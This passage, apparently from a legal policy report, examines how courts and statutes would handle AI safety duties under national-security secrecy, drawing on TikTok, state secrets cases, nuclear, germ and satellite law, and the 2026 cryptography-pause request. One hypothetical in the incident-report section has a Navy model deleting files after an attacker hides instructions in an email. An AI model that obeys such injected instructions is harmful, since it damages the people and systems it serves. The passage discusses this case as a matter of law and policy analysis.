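The government also argued that China could secretly change what Americans saw. That reason is closer to controlling content, but the Court did not have to rule on it because it found that Congress would have passed the law because of the data concerns alone. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but thought it would survive strict scrutiny too. He also welcomed the Court's decision not to consider secret evidence that the government had withheld from TikTok's lawyers.

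### Whether a deployment licence would survive

Suppose Congress required developers to get a licence before deploying any model able to help hackers shut down a hospital. A developer would claim that the law restricts its speech and that of its users. The government could answer that it is preventing attacks, regardless of what opinions the model expresses. *TikTok* would help the government defend Congress's prediction that such models are dangerous, even if no attack had yet happened.

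The Supreme Court stressed that its TikTok ruling was narrow. TikTok had a foreign owner subject to a hostile government, whereas many frontier AI developers are American. An official's order in a two-page letter would also have a weaker claim to judicial deference than a statute based on years of work by Congress.

Licensing also differs from the TikTok law in requiring officials to review each release beforehand. The Supreme Court has struck down licensing schemes that let officials decide which speech to allow without clear standards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it held that a film censorship board had to decide quickly and go to court itself to justify a ban. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it relaxed those requirements for permits unrelated to content, but still required adequate standards and a way to challenge a refusal in court.

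Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a well-designed licensing scheme. The evidence supports this view if officials have to apply technical tests, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack without help. If officials could refuse a licence because a model was "biased" or contrary to the national interest, the scheme would be much closer to film censorship. The same limits would apply whether a civilian agency or the Pentagon ran the scheme.

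### Required safety reports

The First Amendment can also protect a company from having to speak. The most lenient test for such requirements comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose in advertisements that clients who lost might still owe costs. Under that test, a state may require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome.

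In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that test to a California law that made pregnancy centres opposed to abortion tell clients about state-funded abortions. But it said it was not questioning ordinary safety warnings or factual disclosures about products. A mandatory report that a developer's model helped someone break into a water company's computers is probably such a disclosure.

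California has lost when it required companies to give opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a law that made social media companies explain how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. That year the court also blocked a requirement that online companies assess the risk of children seeing harmful material and give the state those assessments on request. The assessments were confidential, so confidentiality does not by itself defeat a free speech claim.

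A developer could use these rulings to challenge SB 53's requirement that it publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. A company that thinks fears of catastrophe are exaggerated might say the state is making it take a side in a political argument. California would answer that a developer can honestly report a low risk, and that the developer is describing a product, not deciding which lawful opinions to allow. California seems to have the better argument, especially when the law requires developers to report incidents and test results. A requirement to explain whether AI threatens humanity would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

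The First Amendment can also help such a statute work. If a federal official orders a developer to omit its own test results from a report that SB 53 requires, the developer can challenge the order as a prior restraint. The developer would have a weaker case for publishing facts it learned from the government. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit let the FBI stop Twitter from publishing the exact number of national-security requests it had received for user data.

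### The 2026 request to pause cryptography research

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, described two new attacks found with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

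*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google later told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. The NSA also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises the *New York Times* account of December 3.

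VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether everyone had agreed, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused. Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google's work almost stopped in November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carried the Reuters story.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and did not mention a pause.

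The NSA is considering further measures, according to Geo News, including security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, a first look for the agency at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. The security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research instead, because there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

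### Whether any law could have compelled a pause

No existing statute clearly lets the government order American companies to stop all research on breaking encryption. The NSA protects the government's own secret systems and has no general authority over private research. Officials can't classify a private lab's findings if the government neither produced nor controls them. The patent secrecy law would apply only if a lab sought a patent, and the nuclear secrecy rules don't cover mathematics. President Trump's June order on frontier models disclaims mandatory licensing.

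Several laws would have supported part of what the NSA wanted:

- **Export controls.** Commerce already controls some tools for breaking encryption and the technology used to develop them. It could probably require a licence before a lab shared that technology with a foreign researcher, even in San Francisco. But an American who works alone and shares nothing has not exported anything.
- **The Defense Production Act.** Officials could demand information about a lab's findings, which might give the NSA its first look. They could also put government work ahead of a lab's other contracts, but that is a poor fit for an order to stop.
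- **A court order.** The government could ask a judge to block publication of a specific attack on a system in use, as it did in *Progressive*. It would have no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act to rely on.

The government's own statements would also have weakened a request for a court order. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). A judge applying Stewart's test would ask why the harm was immediate if three agencies had just denied it. The labs also did not plan to publish their methods, so a judge would have had little to forbid.

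Congress could try to fill the gap with a new statute. A ban on running certain experiments would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing, because the government already regulates how scientists handle dangerous viruses, and the Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to do research. But much of this work is mathematics, and an order not to look for a faster way to factor numbers would come close to forbidding people to think about a problem and write down the answer.

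The companies could also give the government power it now lacks. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to let the agency review his writing, even though his book contained no classified information. If researchers sign similar agreements to get clearances, they may have to submit their papers for review. If their team works for the NSA under contract, officials can classify what it produces. One of the Reuters sources said some foreign cryptographers could then lose access to their own work.

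A lab that felt forced to agree could still sue. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship even though the commission had no power to ban books. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously confirmed that officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it into suppressing speech. A lab would therefore need evidence of a threat, and none has emerged publicly over the cryptography request. Without a threat, the pause was voluntary, and a lab that paused would still owe California any report that SB 53 requires.

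## Enforcing safety duties when the evidence is secret

Suppose a federal statute requires developers to test every model for dangerous cyber abilities before anyone uses it. The Air Force starts using a new model, an employee hints that nobody tested it, and a regulator sues the developer. The statute is valid and covers the model, but the regulator has to prove that no test took place, and the test records are classified. The regulator could lose without any judge deciding whether the developer broke the law.

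The government relies mainly on the state secrets privilege to keep such evidence out of lawsuits. The privilege applies when disclosure would harm national security.

### How the state secrets privilege works

The modern rules come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948, a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine people died, including three civilian observers. The observers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the judge, so he treated negligence as proved and the widows won. The Supreme Court reversed, and set out how the privilege works:

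1. Only the government can claim the privilege. A developer therefore can't escape a lawsuit by calling its own test results a military secret.
2. The head of the department that controls the information must consider the matter personally and make a formal claim.
3. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret. The judge should look harder if the other side badly needs the evidence, but may accept the claim without reading the document.
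4. Once the judge accepts the claim, the privilege is absolute, however much the other side needs the evidence.

The widows could still have continued their case. The Air Force had offered to let them question the three surviving crew members, and nothing suggested that the secret equipment had caused the fire. A regulator could likewise use a developer's unclassified records, if there are any, to prove a breach.

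*Reynolds* also shows the danger of accepting a secrecy claim without reading the document. After the government declassified records of the crash, relatives of the victims accused Air Force officials of lying to the courts about what was secret. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2004) reported that the government denied this. The courts refused to reopen the case. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues that the Supreme Court could have had a judge read the crash report in private. Judges now often read classified statements from officials, but the other side usually can't see them and so can't point out mistakes.

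### When a judge dismisses the whole case

The Ninth Circuit's *Kasza v. Browner* (1998) describes three ways the state secrets privilege can end a lawsuit. The person suing may be unable to prove the claim without the secret evidence, or the defendant may be unable to prove a valid defence without it. A judge can also dismiss a case at the start if its "very subject matter" is secret, as with a lawsuit over a contract to spy. A claim that the Pentagon used an untested model in a covert operation could fail in any of these ways.

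News reports may not help the regulator much. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government stop two former CIA contractors from confirming that the agency had held a prisoner in Poland, although journalists had widely reported it. Even if a newspaper revealed that the Air Force had used an untested model, the government might still stop the developer's engineers from testifying about it.

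When the government prosecutes someone, it can't withhold evidence that matters to the defence and still seek a conviction, as the Court noted in *Reynolds*. A 1980 statute lets judges in criminal cases replace some classified evidence with unclassified summaries, but Congress has passed no general equivalent for civil cases, such as a lawsuit over an unpaid fine.

State regulators may not reach a trial. In 2006, after newspapers reported that phone companies had given customers' calling records to the NSA, officials in several states began investigating the companies, and the federal government sued to stop the investigations. A judge at first refused to block them entirely, but in 2008 Congress barred states from investigating phone companies' alleged help to intelligence agencies. Congress could pass a similar law to shield AI developers from state investigations.

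### Nuclear weapons storage in Hawaii

Environmental law is the closest guide to what would happen to AI duties, because several of its statutes require the armed forces to study risks, admit inspectors and publish their findings. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires a federal agency to study the effects of any major project that would significantly affect the environment. The agency must also publish the study, except for anything it may withhold under the Freedom of Information Act.

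In the 1970s, the Navy built 48 weapons bunkers on Oahu that could hold nuclear weapons. After a short assessment, it decided the work would have no significant effect, so it didn't write a full study. Local groups sued, saying the Navy had ignored the risk of a nuclear accident close to three airfields. But Navy rules forbade officials to say whether the bunkers held any nuclear weapons.

An appeals court tried to get around this by ordering a "hypothetical" study of what could happen if the Navy stored nuclear weapons there. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the order because Congress had exempted properly classified information from publication. If the Navy planned to store nuclear weapons, it would still have to consider the risks in an internal study, but the Court held that whether it had complied was "beyond judicial scrutiny". A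 federal judge applied the ruling to another naval weapons store the next year, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Laine v. Weinberger* (1982).

The duty to study therefore still applied, but no outsider could enforce it. Only superiors could hold an official to account for skipping the study, and they might have wanted the bunkers finished quickly.

Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but stressed that agencies still had to release whatever wasn't classified. The Defense Department's own rules told officials to put secrets in a separate annex where feasible, so that they could publish the rest. A developer could structure a safety report the same way.

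### Hazardous waste at Groom Lake

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 requires federal agencies to list their hazardous waste sites and requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to inspect them. The public is entitled to see the lists and the inspection reports. In 1994, former workers at Area 51, a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, brought two lawsuits under the Act. Helen Frost's husband Robert, a sheet metal worker, had died of a liver disease associated with exposure to chemical smoke, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

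Frost and other workers sued the Air Force for mishandling waste. Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall claimed the privilege over ten categories of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". The Air Force argued that an enemy could piece together harmless facts like a mosaic, so it wouldn't even confirm that the base had hazardous waste. The Ninth Circuit read the classified statements in private, agreed, and dismissed the case because its very subject was secret.

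The second lawsuit, against the EPA for failing to inspect the base, achieved more. After the suit began, the agency inspected the base for three months, gave its report to Nevada officials with security clearances, and signed an agreement with the Air Force on future compliance. The trial judge found that the lawsuit had caused the inspection, though the appeals court later dismissed the inspection claims as moot.

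The trial judge also ruled that the EPA had to publish its reports unless the President granted an exemption, which the Act allows if it is in the "paramount interest" of the United States. President Clinton granted one in September 1995, but only from rules that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorised people. Inspectors could therefore still check the waste, but the workers could not read the findings. President George W. Bush's 2003 renewal likewise left the base's other waste duties in force.

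An exemption under this Act lasts one year, and the President must report it to Congress each January. Judge Tashima argued in *Kasza* that the exemption should replace the privilege for information the Act covers. He warned that otherwise any department head could withhold the same facts in court without renewing the decision or telling Congress. The majority answered that the exemption excuses a base from complying with the Act, while the privilege only keeps evidence out of a lawsuit.

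Tashima's approach would make it clearer who was responsible for the secrecy, but the Supreme Court has since made that approach harder to defend. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Court unanimously held that a surveillance statute had not displaced the state secrets privilege, partly because the statute never mentioned the privilege. If Congress wants judges to hear secret evidence about AI safety, it will have to address the privilege expressly.

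An exemption can also go much further than Clinton's. In April 2026, *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (Trump, 2026) exempted training flights in three western states from most water pollution rules for a year while a lawsuit over the flights was pending. That exemption suspended the safety duties themselves, for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

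### Sonar training off California

Most of the evidence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008) was public. The Navy planned 14 exercises using sonar to find submarines. Environmental groups said that the sound would injure whales and dolphins and that the Navy needed to complete a full environmental study first. The Navy had written a 293-page assessment and concluded that it didn't need to do the full study.

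A trial judge let the exercises continue on six conditions, and the Navy challenged two. One required it to turn off its sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, instead of the 200 yards the Navy had chosen. The other required it to cut sonar power by 75% in certain water conditions. Meanwhile, the executive branch exempted the exercises from two other environmental statutes and approved "alternative arrangements" in place of the usual study.

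The Supreme Court removed both conditions without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law. It deferred to senior officers who said the limits would spoil realistic training, and held that the risk of an unprepared fleet outweighed any harm to the animals. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that military interests "do not always trump other considerations", but he didn't think this case was close.

The other four conditions and the Navy's own precautions remained in place, and the Navy was already preparing a full study. But Lightbody objected in a law journal article that the ruling let the Navy finish its nearly complete exercises, leaving the groups' claims moot. The study was supposed to inform the decision whether to hold the exercises, and it couldn't do that once they were over.

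An AI testing duty could fail in the same way if the armed forces were already using the model. A judge might order the developer to complete the missing tests but would probably not make commanders stop using the model in the meantime. A regulator has a much better chance of getting a useful order if it goes to court before the model is deployed.

### Lawsuits over military systems

A soldier injured by a faulty military AI system generally can't sue the armed forces, but may be able to sue the developer under state law. The developer would probably raise the government contractor defence from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned after a crash off Virginia, and his father blamed the design of the escape hatch. The Court held 5–4 that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if three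 things are true:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The defence stops a jury from punishing a company for a design choice that the government made. It doesn't protect a company just because its customer is the military.

The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that limit in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, decided on April 22, 2026. Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, worked for a Fluor subcontractor at an American air base in Afghanistan. In 2016 he blew himself up there, killing five people and wounding 17, including a soldier named Winston Hencely. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise Nayeb, who built the bomb on the base with tools he didn't need for his job. Hencely sued Fluor, but an appeals court threw out the lawsuit because it arose from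 combat activities.

The Supreme Court revived the negligence suit against Fluor 6–3. Justice Thomas wrote that federal law doesn't displace a claim over conduct the government neither ordered nor authorised. States can usually regulate federal contractors like other companies, and the war zone did not change that. Justice Alito, dissenting with Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, warned that Fluor would blame the Army and demand sensitive documents to prove it. Fluor may still win at trial, and Congress could restore broader protection, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes.

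If a self-driving Army truck hits a soldier, the developer has a good defence when the Army specified that the truck must not brake for obstacles under fire and the developer warned the Army of the danger. The defence is weak if the Army only asked for a truck that could follow a route and the developer decided how to train it. In *Boyle*, the Court gave the similar example of an air conditioner. If the government specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can still add a safety feature that state law requires.

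Many AI systems are probably closer to the air conditioner than to the helicopter hatch. Engineers can specify a hatch's design in a drawing, but a model can pick up behaviors in training that nobody specified. An official who approves a model because it identifies 95% of vehicles correctly hasn't approved the particular mistake that injures someone. The duty to warn covers only dangers the contractor knows about, so it gives a developer a reason to share bad test results but little reason to run more tests.

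Even after *Hencely*, the state secrets privilege could end the soldier's case. In 1987, Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark*. Sailors and their families sued the makers of the ship's anti-missile system, claiming it was defective. In *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992), the Fifth Circuit dismissed their case because a trial would have revealed how the system worked. A developer could likewise avoid paying damages without showing that its product was safe or that the Army had approved the design.

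### Four AI duties and their substitutes

| Duty | What could continue in secret | What that loses |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | Inspectors with clearances check the tests | Outside experts can't judge whether the tests were any good |
| Report incidents | The developer files the secret details with cleared officials | Other companies may not learn of the flaw in time to fix it |
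| Publish a safety summary | The developer moves secrets to an annex that only cleared officials read | The public can't check the riskiest uses |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees complain to an inspector general or a congressional committee | Employees can't take secret facts to the press or most state regulators |

Testing duties are probably the easiest to enforce when the evidence is secret. The EPA's visit to Groom Lake shows that civilian inspectors can enter a secret base and check what the military is doing. An AI inspector with a security clearance could confirm that a developer ran the required tests, repeat some of them, and tell the Pentagon to fix a problem before deployment.

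But a federal inspector and the Pentagon both answer to the President. In the Groom Lake cases, the same team of Justice Department lawyers defended the EPA and the Air Force, and the Ninth Circuit refused to disqualify them. State inspectors would be more independent, but they would need federal clearances, and courts have rarely questioned clearance denials since *Egan*.

A regulator could hold a closed hearing to decide whether to fine a developer, with lawyers who have security clearances representing both sides. This would be fairer than having a judge read a secret statement from only one side. Federal officials would still have to agree to share the evidence, because a judge who has upheld a privilege claim can't order a closed hearing instead. In *Kasza*, the Ninth Circuit held that "no protective procedure" could save the workers' case against the Air Force. If the regulator's decision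 is secret too, other developers won't learn what conduct led to a fine.

Incident reports are easier to split into classified and unclassified parts. Suppose a model that the Navy uses deletes files after an attacker hides instructions in an email. The developer could report the ship's name and the files' contents only to cleared officials. It could still warn civilian customers that the model follows hidden instructions, unless the flaw itself was classified. The Groom Lake precedent supports giving the full report to cleared state officials, but they couldn't use the classified part to warn a hospital.

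An annex works well for a public model that the Pentagon also uses, because most of a safety summary concerns the public version. If the model's existence is secret, *Catholic Action* suggests that the developer could publish nothing and keep the assessment for internal use. Even for a model the public knows about, officials could use the mosaic argument from Groom Lake to classify details that look harmless, such as how many tests the developer ran.

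Reports to congressional committees are a useful check on a department that keeps too much secret. Members can question officials and threaten to cut a programme's funding. But a committee can't fine a developer, secrecy rules limit what its members can say in public, and a majority that supports the President may not ask difficult questions. Congress at least learns from the yearly exemption report under the waste statute that a President has set a duty aside, which it wouldn't necessarily learn from a privilege claim.

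Whistleblowers have several lawful ways to report secret problems. A 1998 statute lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies take an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general. Another statute protects employees of defence contractors who report a substantial danger to public safety to recipients such as a member of Congress or an inspector general. It doesn't cover work for intelligence agencies, which has separate protections.

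None of these laws lets an engineer give classified test results to a state official who isn't cleared to see them. The engineer could go to prison for that, even if state law stopped the company from firing anyone who reports a danger. The Pentagon could also revoke the engineer's clearance, and the company could then say it had to dismiss the engineer because the job required a clearance. The engineer would have to prove retaliation, possibly with documents covered by the privilege. Reporting that the company skipped tests on its public model would be much safer, as long as the engineer used only unclassified company records.

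## How civilian law fared with nuclear, biological and satellite technology

Congress has written civilian statutes for nuclear energy, dangerous germs and satellites that photograph the ground, all of which have military uses. The three statutes are still in force. But Congress exempted much of what the armed forces do with nuclear technology, and officials have controlled satellite images without using the powers in the satellite statute. Only the biological rules regularly subject military sites to civilian inspection.

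### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In October 1945, the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the body controlling atomic energy in peacetime. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against it, and Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put five civilians in charge of a new Atomic Energy Commission. The commission took over the Army's laboratories, factories and bombs.

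The Act made nuclear technology a government monopoly. The government owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and nearly all the plants that could make them, so companies could take part only as its contractors. The monopoly displaced no existing industry, because the government had paid for almost everything.

The War or Navy Secretary could still appeal the commission's decisions to the President, whose ruling was final. The President could also order the commission to hand over bombs to the military. Truman refused the military's request for custody in 1948, but by the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. This change did not require repealing the Act, because Congress had left the decision to the President.

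### Restricted Data

The Act also created a category of secrets called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material in them, and the use of that material to generate energy. Such information is secret from the moment anyone creates it until the government declassifies it.

In 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue containing an article by Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. In 2001, the Energy Department classified parts of SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that a private Australian company had invented. Courts have never settled whether Congress can impose this kind of secrecy on private research, because the *Progressive* case ended before an appeals court ruled.

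Mark and Scher, who use the Act as their model for classifying AI research, recount that physicists, not the Army, began nuclear secrecy. In 1940, Leo Szilard and others began withholding papers, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got that measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. This is good evidence that voluntary secrecy can work for a while in a small field, although the basic science behind the bomb had already been public for years.

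An AI version of Restricted Data would weaken other civilian laws. Suppose Congress classified every method of training a model to attack power grids from the moment it was devised. A developer that discovered such a method could not describe it to a state official who lacked clearance, even if its own staff had done all the work. Because the secrecy would come from a civilian statute, a court would probably find that it overrode a state law requiring the developer to report the details.

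### Private reactors and the military exemption

The government monopoly on reactors lasted eight years, until 1954, when Congress let companies build and own reactors under licences from the commission. In 1964, Congress let them own the fuel too.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 doesn't require the Defense Department to get a licence for a reactor that the President authorises it to acquire, such as one for a submarine. The Atomic Energy Commission's weapons factories also had no outside safety regulator for decades, and the Energy Department is still cleaning up the waste at one of them, Hanford.

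An exemption like this can grow. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the military to have a reactor running at a domestic base by September 30, 2028, with the Army regulating its safety. A reactor that supplies a base with electricity does much the same job as a civilian power station. An AI statute that exempted every model the Pentagon used could likewise exempt an AI assistant that summarises office emails.

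The Act's emergency clause is much narrower. It applies only if Congress declares a war or national emergency, so the President can't trigger it alone. The civilian regulator may then suspend licences, take back nuclear material or order a plant to operate, and the government must pay compensation for damage caused by the last two. By contrast, the Commerce Department needed only a letter to make Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026.

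By the 1970s, critics were objecting that the commission was promoting nuclear power while also regulating its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Promotion and weapons went to a separate agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. The safety regulator has lasted more than 50 years, but its independence is less secure. President Trump dismissed one of its members in June 2025, and *Slaughter* would now make such a dismissal very hard to challenge.

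### What the states kept

In 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. In *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court held that federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, apart from limited powers that Congress left to the states. A state therefore can't use fear of radiation as its reason for banning a plant. But the Court upheld California's law because the state had an economic reason for it. A plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for replacement power.

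In November 1974, Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plutonium plant in Oklahoma, discovered that plutonium had contaminated her body and her apartment. She died in a car crash days later. In the injury lawsuit that followed, a jury ordered the company to pay her estate $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that only the federal government could punish unsafe conduct at a nuclear plant. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 5–4 in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984). It acknowledged that it was awkward to let a jury punish what a state legislature couldn't regulate, but it found that Congress had expected ordinary injury lawsuits to continue.

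The Court also allowed some state-law suits by whistleblowers. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), it unanimously let a worker who had reported uranium contamination sue her employer for emotional distress.

In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), a mining company challenged Virginia's ban on uranium mining, arguing that legislators really feared radiation from processing the ore. The Court upheld the ban 6–3 because the Atomic Energy Act regulates processing but not mining on private land. Three of the six justices refused to examine the legislators' motives, while the other three thought the case didn't require a broad ruling on that question. A state that regulates a technology's safety while citing another purpose therefore has some protection, but no majority opinion to rely on.

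In all four cases, the justices based their decisions on what Congress had written and did not treat uranium's military importance as a reason to displace state law. If Congress passed a comprehensive AI safety statute, states might lose the power to set testing standards but keep the power to allow injury lawsuits, protect whistleblowers and make decisions about electricity for data centres. Congress could remove the remaining powers too, but it would need to do so clearly.

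### Dangerous germs

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. When Congress later regulated dangerous germs, the military needed them mainly for defensive research, so it had less reason to resist civilian rules than with the atomic bomb.

Congress passed the main statute in 2002, after someone killed five people by mailing anthrax spores. Organisations must register before they possess, use or transfer any of about 60 "select agents", which include anthrax bacteria, the Ebola virus and large amounts of ricin. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. Registered laboratories must admit inspectors and report any theft, loss or release. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run the system.

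Federal agencies have to register too, and the rules contain no general exemption for national defence. In July 2019, the CDC ordered the Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to stop work on select agents because of safety failures, including problems with decontaminating wastewater. The laboratory did not fully resume that work until 2020. The order is the best precedent for a civilian AI regulator with authority over military developers. But the CDC cited national security when it declined to release details of its decision, so outsiders could not judge how serious the failures were.

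The rules have also failed to cover some dangers. In 2015, officials found that an Army site in Utah had for years been sending out live anthrax samples that it believed were dead. The rules didn't cover dead samples, so the laboratories that received the anthrax took fewer precautions. The civilian agencies responded in 2017 by requiring laboratories to prove that their methods of killing germs worked.

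Courts have rarely dealt with the select agent system, but one case shows how a statute can fail in court without being unconstitutional. In 2018, a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge against a man accused of possessing ricin because the criminal statute referred to particular sections of the regulations, and officials had moved ricin to another section years earlier. Congress corrected the reference in 2019.

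Federal policy on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a germ more dangerous or better able to spread, has changed much more often. The Obama administration paused funding for some of this work in 2014. The Trump administration replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews in 2017, and the Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until his science office replaced the 2024 policy. The order also ended such funding in countries of concern, such as China. The office missed its 120-day deadline.

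These policies work mainly through conditions on federal grants. A company that pays for its own experiment can avoid them unless its germ is a select agent or another law applies. An AI safety policy that relied on federal contracts would have the same weakness, because a developer could avoid it by not selling to the government.

### Licensing satellites

Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act in 1992, after spy satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union for three decades but before any American company sold detailed images from its own satellites.

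Under the provisions in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2017), a company needs a licence from the Commerce Department and must operate its satellites so as to "preserve the national security of the United States". Commerce can fine a company up to $10,000 for each day it breaks the rules, but must ask a judge to suspend the company's licence. The department must take public comments on its regulations, and companies can challenge final decisions about licence conditions and penalties under the Administrative Procedure Act. A developer facing an export control has far weaker protections.

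Commerce can also impose "shutter control", which means temporarily limiting what a company photographs or releases. The current rules, in eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), call this a limited-operations directive. The Defense or State Secretary decides that one is necessary, and Commerce issues it. Whether a company can use it depends on what its competitors sell:

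| Licence tier | Who else sells similar images | Shutter control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies outside the American licensing system | No |
| 2 | Only companies with American licences | Yes |
| 3 | Nobody | Yes, and officials can add temporary conditions |

When a foreign company starts selling comparable images, the Commerce Department can move an American satellite to a lower tier, which ends the stricter conditions. This is sensible because restricting an American company does little for security if an enemy can buy the same picture elsewhere.

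The government has never formally used shutter control, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026). When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. Reporters Without Borders called this "disguised censorship". KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking site, points out that news organisations had no secrecy order to challenge, because the company was fulfilling a contract.

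### The 2026 restrictions on images of the Middle East

In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, the satellite company Planet Labs started delaying its images of the Gulf, first by four days and then by 14. A spokesperson told The Spokesman-Review that this was "not the result of a directive or requirement from any government" (*Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*).

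On April 4, Planet told customers that the government had asked all satellite companies to withhold images of the region indefinitely. Planet agreed to do so until the conflict ended, except for images it considered urgent or in the public interest. Its competitor Vantor also limited access but told CJR that it had received no explicit request. Both companies sell to American intelligence agencies, as Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) notes, so they had a commercial reason to cooperate.

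The government had a real security concern, because an enemy could use a fresh picture of an air base to choose targets, and a company can't easily tell who will see an image it sells. But Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay solved the targeting problem and that he doubted an indefinite one was necessary. Journalists had already used Planet's images to investigate a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people.

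The restrictions didn't keep the damage to American bases secret. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, reports that the *Washington Post* studied 128 images from Iranian state-affiliated media, checked 109 of them against pictures from a European satellite programme, and found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. The United States later asked for European restraint too, in a diplomatic request sent on May 26, and the European Union began delaying some images by 24 hours, according to InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026).

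SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet started restoring access in July. Access was still partial in November, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* opinion piece. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

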